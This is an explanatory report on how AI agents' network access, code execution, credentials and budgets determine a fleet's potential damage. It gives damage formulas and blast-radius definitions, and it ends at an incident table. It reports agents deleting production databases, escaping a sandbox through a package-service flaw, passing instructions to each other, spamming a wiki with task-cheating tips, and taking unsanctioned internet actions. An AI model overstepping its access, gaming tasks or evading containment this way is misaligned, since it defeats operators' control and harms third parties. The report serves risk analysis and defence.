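# How access to tools, networks and computing power determines the damage a fleet of AI agents could do

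## AI agents, their numbers and the access they are given

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop and can take actions through software tools as well as write text. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot built on an LLM answers a question and stops, while an agent built on the same model can open a file, run a test, read the error message, edit the file and try again, for hours if necessary, without human input. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on the definition "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

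Companies use agents to write software, search the web, answer customers and move data between systems, often running many at once. The agents differ greatly in what they can access. Some only produce text for a person to read, while others browse the open internet, run code they have just written, hold company passwords or spend money. This report examines how much that difference affects the damage a large number of agents could do and how easily their operators could stop them.

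### How text becomes an action

A language model on its own only outputs text. It acts through an ordinary program around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request for a tool in the agreed format, the harness runs the matching code and adds the result to the conversation. The model then processes the longer conversation and produces its next output, which may be another tool call.

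*Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI*, from Tom's Hardware, uses a function named `run_command` as its example. The function takes a line of text, runs it as a command in a software project's folder and returns whatever the command printed. Its description lists build commands and tests as the allowed uses, but that list is only text given to the model. Whether another command would run depends on the function's code and the computer it runs on. If the code passes every line straight to the operating system, an agent can delete files by outputting a command to do so.

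An instance is one running session of an agent. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions to measure how many a computer system can serve at once. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes sessions that run for up to 200 turns of the loop, with accumulated text that grows past 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Most outputs are short tool calls and edits, with longer stretches of reasoning in between. One instance can therefore act a hundred times or more before a person looks at the result.

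Many instances of the same model can run at the same time, each with its own conversation and tools. A fleet is either all the instances that one operator runs, such as a bank, or all the instances built on one model. A popular model's fleet is spread across thousands of customers, and a flaw in the model is present in every instance. Engineers call it a correlated failure when many instances misbehave for the same reason.

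### Four kinds of access

An access grant is anything an instance has permission to use. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems, lists nine kinds of resource an agent can affect through its tools: files, command execution, the network, browser sessions, credentials, cloud infrastructure, code repositories, stored memory and physical devices. Four broader kinds of access cover most of that list.

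Network access is the most familiar kind of access. A travel assistant that looks up train times needs to connect to the railway's website. Engineers call this outbound network access, which means a program's ability to contact systems outside the environment it runs in. The assistant can use the same connection to send out anything else it has read.

When an office worker gives an agent a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the agent usually writes a short program and runs it, an ability called code execution. The program can do whatever the computer allows, so careful operators run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks it can reach.

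Credentials are passwords, keys and tokens that prove the right to use a system. An AI assistant that sorts someone's email, for example, holds a token for the mailbox. When the assistant deletes a message, the mail server checks the token but not whether the owner would have approved the deletion.

The last kind of access is to computing power and money. An agent that reorders printer paper has a spending limit on a company account. An agent that can rent cloud servers also has a budget, even if no one thinks of it that way, because servers cost money by the hour. It could use those servers to run more agents.

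The four usually come together. In an example from *Clawed and Dangerous*, a coding agent writes files, runs commands, enters a repository and triggers changes in the cloud during a single task. The paper catalogues resources because many agent failures depend on what an action can reach as well as on whether something induces the model to act.

The useful measure of a fleet's access is the access share, the fraction of instances that hold a given grant. If 200 of a company's 10,000 instances hold a password to the payroll system, the access share for that password is 2 percent.

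### Granted access, effective access and blast radius

That 2 percent measures granted access, which is what the operator meant an instance to reach. Effective access, which is what the instance can actually reach, can easily differ. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) uses the term "effective authority" for what an agent can cause given its combined tools, credentials, network reach and enforced controls.

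In their example, which comes from a real team, three developers had switched off the prompt that asks a person to approve each command, because the interruptions slowed the work. Their machines also held credentials that could reach the company's live databases. Neither fact looks alarming alone, but during ordinary debugging two of the agents issued commands that delete whole tables from live systems. The company lost nothing, because these were scratch tables that the developers had recently made and meant to rebuild. The agents also stayed within what the operator allowed and intended, so these were not unsanctioned actions. But no control in the set-up distinguished a scratch table from a critical one, so the agents could have deleted production data while helping with debugging. Salomon and colleagues offer this single anonymised case from a security company as an illustration and do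 not estimate how common such set-ups are.

An agent can also give people access they haven't been granted. A health-care governance specialist quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describes a worker without clearance for patient records obtaining them through a cleared colleague's agent.

Blast radius is everything that one error or compromise can affect before a new authorisation is needed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties it to an incident that a practitioner self-reported in spring 2026, in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. The company had expected the database and its backups to fail separately, but the same credentials reached both, so the backups were unrecoverable. Jarmak adds that a warning in the agent's instructions does not shrink the blast radius, because the agent's process still holds the same credentials. The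 list of allowed uses attached to `run_command` has the same weakness if no code enforces it.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) turns the idea into a formula for agents that delegate work to other agents. For the agent at position $i$ in a chain of delegation,

$$BR_{\max}(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) \cap \{r : \mathrm{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\mathrm{consumed}}(p_i)\}$$

Here $S(p_i)$ is the agent's scope of permissions and $R(S(p_i))$ is the set of resources that this scope reaches. Each resource $r$ has a damage weight, $\mathrm{blast}(r)$, between 0 and 1, which the infrastructure assigns when the system goes into service. The agent has a damage budget, $\beta_{\max}$, which its actions use up. A resource lies inside the blast radius only if the scope reaches it and the remaining budget covers its weight. An agent that has used 0.3 of a 0.5 budget has 0.2 left, so a test server with weight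 0.1 is still within its radius, but a customer database with weight 0.6 is not, even if the agent's permissions cover it.

It follows as a theorem that if no agent delegates more scope or remaining budget than it has, a sub-agent's blast radius always lies inside its parent's, and an attacker who takes over the sub-agent gains only what that position allowed. This result depends heavily on the condition. A sub-agent that finds a broader credential in its environment, as the debugging agents could have done, has an effective scope larger than the $S(p_i)$ in the formula.

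Containment means keeping an agent's effects within limits that its operator can enforce, and being able to stop the agent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual design as nested limits: a sandbox around the process, then isolated files, restricted networks, a cap on how often the agent can call outside services, and a cap on spending. The paper notes that tighter limits also reduce what the agent can accomplish, so the designer looks for the tightest sandbox in which the task is still possible. Jarmak cites an account of a year of agent deployments inside one organisation, where narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information and broad ones let small mistakes do large damage. Jarmak proposes separating permission to read from permission to write, so that an agent can read widely, within limits on sensitive data, but needs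 a fresh, narrow permission for each consequential write.

### How many agents the hardware could run

The best current estimate of how many AI agents could run at once comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents simultaneously on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Li and Bye count each continuously running session as one agent, which this report calls an instance.

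Li and Bye start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. AI chips need this fast type of memory, which is in short supply, so the shipments limit how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye convert the shipments into an equivalent number of GB300s, a recent Nvidia data-centre chip, and multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can serve at once.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the frontier figure more narrowly as about 30 to 170 million concurrent agents, with 30 to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Because these agents can run around the clock, each one works about as many hours a week as four full-time workers, and 1.9 billion of them would match the hours of 8 billion people working full time. This comparison counts only hours, not the quality of the work.

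The range from 30 million to 1.9 billion agents spans a factor of more than sixty, and nearly all of it comes from the last step, the number of agents per chip. That number depends on the model, the software, the length of the sessions and how long users will wait, because a system that answers more slowly can serve more agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 in a first round of benchmarks, about forty times the 1.4 reported for the older H200. Epoch AI's model of the two chips puts the difference at a factor of eight. Artificial Analysis cautions that its staff, not Nvidia, configured the H200 systems it tested, so those may have more room for improvement. Because the number of agents per chip is so uncertain, the population estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

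The amount of agent work that the AI chips sold to date worldwide could support rose 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). (Inference is the running of a finished model, as opposed to training it.) A Russian trade-press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the details. The period is the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the 90 percent range is 4.2 to 5.1. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to a stored conversation of 262,000. Memory matters greatly under such a load, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supplied about 73 percent of the agent capacity with only half of the raw computing power. Epoch AI expects growth to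 slow, partly because the step from the GB300 to its successor multiplies capacity by about 2.2, while the step from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied it by 8.

However, the index measures potential capacity, and actual use may be lower. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of the calculated throughput. Data centres may open late, and companies also use computing power for training and research. Demand is the largest unknown. According to Li and Bye, the leading developers' annualised revenue will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Their main agent estimate implies revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion at current prices, even if only a fifth of the computing power serves paying customers. Falling prices would close part of that gap without leaving any chips idle, because the same agents would bring in less revenue. Stewart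 reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been dropping by about 47 percent a quarter.

Figures on actual use are less complete. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, used 7.3 trillion tokens as of August 2026, compared with 1.4 trillion for people (both seven-day averages). More than 85 percent of the agents' tokens were stored text that they were rereading. These figures cover traffic on only one platform and do not show how many agents were running.

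### Two fleets of the same size

In all of these figures, one session counts as one agent, whatever its tools. Two companies might each run 100,000 instances of the same model. The first company's instances sort customer emails into categories and have no network access, no passwords and no way to run code. The second company's instances write and deploy software, with internet access, a command line, credentials for live systems and an account for renting servers.

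The two fleets are equal in Epoch AI's arithmetic, but they could do different amounts of damage. Suppose a flaw in the shared model makes every instance in both fleets misbehave on the same afternoon. The first company would get 100,000 streams of wrong labels and could end the trouble by ignoring them. The second might lose databases and find its passwords copied to machines it does not own, and ending the sessions would not restore the data or take back the passwords.

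This report examines the claim that how much damage a fleet could do, and how easily its operator could stop it, depends more on the share of running agents with network access, code execution, credentials or budgets than on the total number of agents. On this view, a company that doubled its fleet without issuing any new credentials would change its risk less than one that gave its production credentials to another 1% of its agents.

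## A model of fleet damage

A short formula makes the claim precise enough to test. The inputs are round numbers invented for illustration, and no one has measured the actual values for a real fleet.

### The damage formula

Sort a fleet's instances into classes according to what they can reach. The damage to expect over a fixed period, say a month, is

$$\text{Expected damage} = N \times m \times \sum_k a_k d_k$$

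Here $N$ is the number of instances, $m$ is the chance that any one of them acts harmfully during the month, $a_k$ is the share of instances in access class $k$, and $d_k$ is the most damage one instance in that class can do. $N \times m$ is the expected number of instances that misbehave, and the sum is the average damage each could do. The result is an upper estimate because most misbehaving agents do less damage than they could.

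Suppose a company runs 100,000 instances. Most only write text, some run code in a sandbox, and a few hold administrator credentials for live systems. Let one unit of damage be the cost of correcting one wrong answer.

| Access class | Share | Instances | Damage per instance ($d$) | Share × damage | Part of expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90% | 90,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Sandboxed code | 9.9% | 9,900 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.0% |
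| Production administrator | 0.1% | 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 98.1% |

The products add up to 101.89. If $m$ is 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is about 1,019 units a month. Taking away the 100 administrators' credentials would lower it by 98 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for shutting down all 90,000 text-only instances.

With the same numbers, if the company doubled its fleet by adding 100,000 text-only instances, expected damage would rise by 10 units, or 1 percent. If it instead gave administrator credentials to another 1 percent of its existing instances, expected damage would rise almost elevenfold.

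This result comes from the wide range of damage values, from 1 to 100,000 units. If an administrator could do only 1,000 units of damage, administrators would account for about 35 percent of the total, and the other classes would deserve most of the attention. The shares must also reflect the access instances actually have. If a configuration mistake let just 1 percent of the sandboxed instances reach production, those 99 instances would add as much expected damage as the whole administrator class.

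To estimate $d$, an operator has to consider more than passwords. Jarmak lists file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens and "services willing to act on its behalf" among the capabilities that determine an agent's blast radius. Those services are easy to miss because a review of the agent's own permissions would not find them.

### What counts as harmful

$m$ depends heavily on what counts as a harmful act. *Wink* (2026), which describes a system for correcting coding agents while they work, detected misbehaviour in 29 percent of 42,807 sessions from five weeks of production use. In 6.6 percent of sessions, the agent made changes that no one had requested. At that rate, if each of the 100 administrators ran one session a month, about seven of them would make an unrequested change every month.

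Most such changes do no serious harm. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns that made the developer object. In 90.5 percent of these episodes, the result was extra effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. An operator who includes every small annoyance in a high $m$ therefore has to use a small $d$. The 1 in 10,000 in the example covers only serious harm.

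An operator also has no general method for proving in advance that $m$ is zero for a given agent. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break a fixed set of permissions. They imagine an agent that runs an arbitrary computation and deletes everything if the computation finishes. To decide whether this agent will break its permissions, a program would have to determine whether the computation finishes, and no program can do that for every computation. An operator can still gather good evidence about a particular agent, but the theorem is a reason to limit $d$ as well as $m$.

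The published model most similar to the damage formula is in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity. It adapts the calculation that banks use for expected losses on loans. For a single agent, it multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its blast radius, meaning the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within its scope. Severity is lower if someone can detect the action in time and repair the damage. An agent that can delete a table with a tested backup is therefore less dangerous than one with the same reach and no backup. The fleet formula includes this difference in $d$ but doesn't show it separately.

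Nagaraj and Lee also break down the probability. If each step of a session carries a chance $h$ of a harmful action, a session of $T$ steps has a chance of $1-(1-h)^T$. A 200-step session reaches the example's 1 in 10,000 when each step carries a chance of about 1 in 2 million. (They describe the effect of doubling the number of steps as more than proportional, but their formula gives slightly less than double.)

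They warn against multiplying averages, because the factors tend to rise together. In their simulation of an imaginary customer-service deployment, 3 percent of sessions came under attack. An attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4 to 18 percent per step, cut the recoverable part of the damage from 85 to 25 percent, and multiplied the reach by 2.5. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true average was $1,775. The inputs are invented, so the factor of 2.1 is not an estimate for real deployments, but the factors would also rise together in a fleet. An attacker has more reason to go after an agent with an administrator password than one that sorts emails. If attacks raised $m$ to 1 in 1,000 for the administrators alone, expected damage in the example would grow almost tenfold, even though the number of agents and their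 access stayed the same. A more careful version of the formula would give each class its own $m_k$.

### The chance of at least one harmful instance

Expected damage is an average, and in the example the damage in a given month is rarely close to it. With 100 administrators and an $m$ of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one administrator acts harmfully in a given month is about 1 percent. In the months when none does, damage averages about 19 units, all from the instances with less access. In a month when one does, damage could exceed 100,000 units.

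So an operator also needs to know how likely the bad month is. Each instance with dangerous access stays harmless with probability $1-m$. If a fleet has $aN$ such instances and they fail independently, the chance that they all stay harmless is $(1-m)^{aN}$, which gives

$$P(\text{at least one harmful instance}) = 1-(1-m)^{aN}$$

With $N$ at 100,000 and $m$ at 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 5 percent if 0.5 percent of the instances hold the access, about 39 percent if 5 percent do, and about 99 percent if 50 percent do.

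Because the curve flattens near certainty, a restriction does less to lower the chance of an incident when the share is high. An operator that cuts the share from 50 to 25 percent halves the expected number of incidents but still has a 92 percent chance of at least one. Cutting the share from 0.5 to 0.25 percent nearly halves the chance of any incident.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version for harmful outputs, in which each query has its own probability $p_i$:

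$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce harmful output, and that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the set of queries grows. It used 900 test queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86 percent of its forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A fleet's risk is probably also concentrated in a few cases. An agent reading a web page that an attacker has prepared is far more likely to misbehave than one formatting a table, and an average $m$ hides this difference.

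Small tests can miss rare failures even without such a tail. If $m$ is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 90 percent chance of showing no harmful action. If the company then deployed 50,000 instances with the same access, at least one would almost certainly take a harmful action.

### Failures with a shared cause

The probability formula assumes that instances fail independently. Suppose instead that a flaw in the shared model makes either every instance or none misbehave in a given month, and that the chance of a bad month is still 1 in 10,000. The share of instances with dangerous access then determines the severity of an incident but not its probability. Whether that share is 0.5, 5 or 50 percent, the chance that at least one instance with dangerous access causes harm is 0.01 percent, but a bad month would involve 500, 5,000 or 50,000 such instances.

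Linking the failures does not change expected damage, provided that each instance can damage different things, because the expected total is still the sum of each instance's expected damage. The company in the first example still expects to lose about 1,019 units a month, but it now has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of losing about 10 million units, and otherwise loses nothing.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between. Software written by agents provides some evidence against independence. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screening, and the researchers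 ran these on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A company that splits its fleet between several models therefore removes only some of the shared causes, since all the agents may still receive the same confusing instructions. Diversity did help, as the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs when three programs voted on each answer. But the experiment measured errors in finished programs, not harmful actions, so it gives no estimate of how closely a fleet's failures would be linked.

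More capable models may also make more correlated errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research that found this pattern across many pairs of models. Within one company, using a single base model is already the norm, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes to the cost of maintaining several models and the convenience of standardising on one.

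Insurers face the same problem when one event can trigger claims from many customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes between dependence on a few model providers, external events that hit otherwise independent deployments, and harm from interactions between agents. It notes that providers run several model families that fail in different ways, which limits the risk of depending on a few providers. It adds that a new model can change the risk for many customers at once, even if it has no flaw, because it makes their agents more capable.

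To calculate how a shared cause affects a large fleet, Nagaraj and Lee split each agent's damage into a part from a common shock and a part particular to that agent. As the fleet grows, only the parts particular to each agent average out. In their simulation, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover a 1-in-100 outcome. The reserve per agent falls to $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 if all 256 run on one base model.

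Another of their theorems comes close to the claim about access share. Suppose that only a fraction $g$ of the fleet is exposed to the shock, and that the damage is irreversible. In simplified notation, the average damage per agent across the worst outcomes in a very large fleet is

$$F = D\left[\,p_0 + \frac{s}{t}\,g\,(1-r)\,(p_1-p_0)\right]$$

An agent's catastrophic action does damage $D$. The action has probability $p_0$ in normal conditions, or $p_1$ if the agent is exposed and the shock occurs. The shock has probability $s$. The strength of prevention, $r$, runs from 0 to 1, and $t$ is the fraction of outcomes that counts as the worst, such as 0.01 for the worst 1 percent. The formula holds when $s$ is no larger than $t$.

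Fleet size does not appear in this expression, but $F$ is an average per agent, so total damage still grows in proportion to the number of agents. Halving the exposed share cuts the damage from the shock by as much as a preventive control that works half the time. The theorem assumes that monitoring always comes too late to stop an irreversible action, but a reviewer who can hold a bank transfer before it leaves would also lower the damage.

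### Several agents with the same key

The damage formula adds up what each instance could destroy, which overstates the total when several instances can destroy the same thing. Suppose all 100 administrators hold the password to one database, and losing it would do 100,000 units of damage. If they all misbehave together, the formula gives a loss of 10 million units, but the true loss is 100,000 because there is only one database.

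Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation Under Post-Quantum Authentication Costs*, treat this overlap formally. Their simple score goes through every credential that an attacker might steal and adds the value of everything it reaches, multiplied by the chance of the theft. A service that ten credentials can reach enters the sum ten times. Their exact measure counts each service once:

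$$BR_{\text{exact}}=\sum_v w(v)\,\Pr\Big(\bigcup_x E_x\Big)$$

Here $w(v)$ is the value of service $v$, and the union covers every event $E_x$ in which someone compromises a point that leads to $v$. The exact figure never exceeds the simple score, and the two are close when the events are independent and unlikely. Taipale and Lainio therefore use the simple score to search for good designs and recommend the exact figure where the events are likely or strongly linked.

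The expected loss from the 100 administrators depends heavily on whether their failures are correlated. If they fail independently, the chance of losing the database is just under 1 percent and the expected loss is 995 units, close to the damage formula's 1,000. If they all fail together, the chance is 0.01 percent and the expected loss is 10 units, so the formula overstates the expected loss a hundredfold.

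This is an exception to both the formula and the claim about access share. When all administrators hold the same key and fail together, the expected loss is the same for one administrator as for 10,000. Further grants add risk only to the extent that the agents fail independently or that each new credential opens something the others do not.

Dividing up the systems behind the keys directly limits what a stolen key can expose. Taipale and Lainio simulated this using recorded traffic between services and invented risk figures. They split the services into as many as six groups, each with its own credential issuer, so that a stolen issuer key exposed only one group. Compared with a single group, this reduced average expected damage by up to 36 percent while keeping added delay within a set limit. Giving each agent a separate password to the same database would not have this effect, because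 any one password would still open the whole database.

### When the number of agents matters

In both the damage formula and the probability formula, $N$ and $a_k$ appear only as a product. A thousand administrators contribute the same expected damage whether they make up 1 percent of a fleet of 100,000 or 0.1 percent of a fleet of a million. A company that doubles its fleet and keeps every share the same doubles its expected damage, as it would by doubling the shares instead.

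The arithmetic supports the claim that the total number of agents is a poor guide to damage when a few of them hold most of the dangerous access. It does not show that the share of agents with that access matters more than the total. The number of agents in each access class is a better measure, and limiting the share with dangerous access helps control that number as a fleet grows.

A share also cannot exceed 1. In the first example the administrator share could grow a thousandfold before reaching that limit, but in a fleet where half the agents already have production access, that share can only double. After that, exposure can grow only with more agents or more powerful credentials. The number of agents has no such mathematical limit, and it can depend on access, because an agent with a budget for cloud servers could start more instances.

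A more serious difficulty is that the formula treats the shares as fixed. Suppose that none of a company's agents has production access, but that its controls contain one gap, such as a forgotten server with an old password. An agent that looks for a way in has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. A single agent will almost certainly fail, but if 10,000 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

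$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one discovers how to gain access is about 86 percent. If that agent can tell the others, they all gain access at once, and the effective share goes from zero to 100 percent. A large fleet that starts with little access can therefore gain a lot, because its size makes the discovery likely.

This argument holds only if the attempts differ. Ten thousand copies that all try the same password amount to one attempt, so the similarity that makes a fleet fail together also makes it worse at searching. In practice, copies can make different attempts because language models choose their outputs partly at random. Jones and colleagues found that sampling a model repeatedly can produce useful instructions even for a query it usually refuses.

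The agents also need a way to look, such as a network connection or a command line, and a way to share what they find. A text-only agent whose output goes to a single reader has neither. The model should therefore count only the agents able to probe the gap, which means access also affects the calculation at an earlier stage. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a real case against which to check this reasoning.

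Numbers can matter in a similar way when a compromise spreads between agents. Nagaraj and Lee use a result from epidemiology. If each agent connects to $c$ others on average, and a compromise crosses each connection with probability $q$, then each compromised agent compromises an average of $\beta=cq$ others. Outbreaks stay small when $\beta$ is below 1, but when it is above 1 an outbreak can reach a large fraction $S$ of the fleet, where $S=1-e^{-\beta S}$.

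Fleet size affects $\beta$ only if it changes the number of connections, as it does when agents share a workspace. Suppose all agents read and write on one message board, and a compromised agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the problem to each of the others. In a fleet of 500, $\beta$ is about 0.5 and outbreaks die out. In a fleet of 2,000, it is about 2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches roughly 80 percent of the agents. Splitting the 2,000 agents among four separate boards would bring $\beta$ back to about 0.5 on each. Nagaraj and Lee caution that such divisions limit an outbreak that begins in one place, but that an attacker able to start one in every group gets around them.

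### Formal definitions of blast radius

Published definitions of blast radius measure different things, and some don't measure damage. Nagaraj and Lee define it as the quantity of things within an action's scope, while Taipale and Lainio define it as the value of the services that a compromise exposes.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, defines blast radius as a distance between two actions. Parisel places a company's systems on a tree, with the whole company at the root, divisions and departments on the branches, and individual resources at the ends. Two actions are far apart if the branches leading to their resources meet near the root, and sensitive resources increase the distance by up to a factor of two. In Parisel's example, the blast radius is about 0.22 for a pair of sensitive actions in finance and engineering, and about 0.014 for a pair within one finance team.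 Reading a database and deleting it are zero distance apart, because both actions use the same resource. Parisel states that the measure does not express severity, so it cannot serve as $d$ in the damage formula.

Parisel's theory does help with counting the shares. It defines an agent's effective autonomy as its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. For example, an agent with no production access may still write to a queue that an administrator agent reads. A count based only on the first agent's passwords would class it as harmless, while Parisel's method would add the administrator's actions to its total if the link met the company's risk threshold. The method is deliberately cautious, since being able to influence the administrator does not guarantee control over it. Parisel also proves that if a group of agents has a dangerous combination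 of powers, every larger group that includes those agents has it too.

*Bounded Agents* defines an agent's "maximal blast radius" as the set of resources that both the agent's permissions and its remaining damage budget allow. The paper's monotonicity theorem states that delegation never enlarges this set.

The proof covers the two conditions, permissions and budget, separately. At each delegation, the system gives the sub-agent only the permissions that its parent holds and its own role allows, so permissions cannot expand. The maximum budget cannot rise either, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent's budget. The sub-agent therefore has no more budget left than its parent, and a smaller remaining budget allows access to fewer resources. Since neither condition can loosen at any step, the result holds for the whole chain.

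A sub-agent must inherit its parent's spending. Suppose a parent has spent 0.4 of its budget of 0.5, so it can no longer reach a server with a weight of 0.3. A sub-agent with the same permissions and a fresh budget of 0.5 could still reach that server.

The theorem assumes that permissions only narrow, that spending accumulates along the chain, and that each resource has the same damage weight for every agent. It also depends on trustworthy infrastructure outside the model to enforce these conditions and update the budget before each action. Under the theorem, the blast radius can stay the same from one agent to the next, so a long chain is not necessarily safer than a short one.

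Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only one position in one chain, not a fleet. *Bounded Agents* assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions, and its tests include an attack that gets past the controls by reading data in one session and sending it out in another. The theorem also does not cap the combined spending of separate sessions. If a shared flaw affected 1,000 sessions, each with a damage budget of 0.5, they could spend 500 in total while each stayed within its own limit. Capping the total would require a budget shared by all the sessions.

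## Network access

Network access makes it hard to estimate $d$, the term in the damage formula for the most damage one instance can do. An agent with a connection may find passwords, services and people that its operator never listed. Operators restrict outbound access to different degrees, and each restriction prevents some useful work.

### Four levels of outbound access

| Level | What an agent can do | What it cannot do | Tasks that become impossible |
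|---|---|---|---|
| None | Work with the files and software already in its environment | Contact any outside system | Installing a missing software library, checking today's prices, publishing a website |
| Approved destinations | Use the listed services, such as a railway's timetable | Contact any other address directly | Research that could lead to any website |
| Filtered or cached web | Read live pages through a filter, or stored copies of pages | Log in, post or submit forms, if the filter works | Booking a ticket or answering a customer and, with stored copies, anything that needs current information |
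| Open internet | Contact any public system, open accounts, publish | Enter systems that need a password or payment it lacks | Only those that also need credentials or money |

An agent with no internet access usually still has one connection, to the computers that run its model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets this level of access as the default for tests of hacking ability. The sandbox may contact only the model's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model. The API's access keys stay outside the sandbox, and the tester must confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox can reach nothing else.

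A list of approved destinations is less strict than it looks, because each destination has its own connections, which an agent may be able to use. Suppose a travel assistant may contact only a translation service, and that service will fetch and translate any web page. The assistant can then read most of the web by asking the service for pages. The operator therefore has to know what each approved destination will do on request, as well as who runs it.

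OpenAI used such a list for the test that led to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents could only install software packages, through an internal service that kept copies from public sources (OpenAI, 2026). They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the open internet.

Agents can also communicate through a destination that stores what they send. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but left instructions for one another in a shared package store, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. In the outbreak formula, the store raised the number of connections per agent, which was supposed to be zero.

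### Reading the web and acting on it

Filtered access depends on separating reading from acting, which the web does only partly. To read a page, a program sends another computer a request containing the page's address, and the program can add its own text to that address. Many sites log every address requested. Some also change something when a request arrives, as when opening a link in an email confirms a subscription.

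On a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, outside researchers found that agents they attribute to OpenAI had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times, Fortune (2026) reports. The requests left the agents' queries about crime data, along with one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read. Large numbers of queries can also slow a service for everybody else. Willison reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found hundreds of thousands of queries to its data service when it looked for activity by OpenAI's agents.

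OpenAI's agents also wrote to a site that they were only supposed to read. In May 2026, agents doing timed web-research tasks found they could post to DSEWiki, an old German wiki for programmers, and kept posting after its administrator began deleting the pages (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, 2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts from the agents (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The agents used the pages to share tips on cheating in their tasks, and OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, meaning a failure to follow human intentions (Fortune, 2026).

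Giving an agent stored copies of web pages limits what it can affect, because its requests never reach the live sites. However, the agent can see only pages that someone saved in advance, as they were when saved. Those pages can still contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead agents.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a test that used the open internet and went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents had to find a way through a network and retrieve a protected piece of data.

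AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters, which normally block help with hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models, and the rest of the table was calculated by subtraction.

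| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

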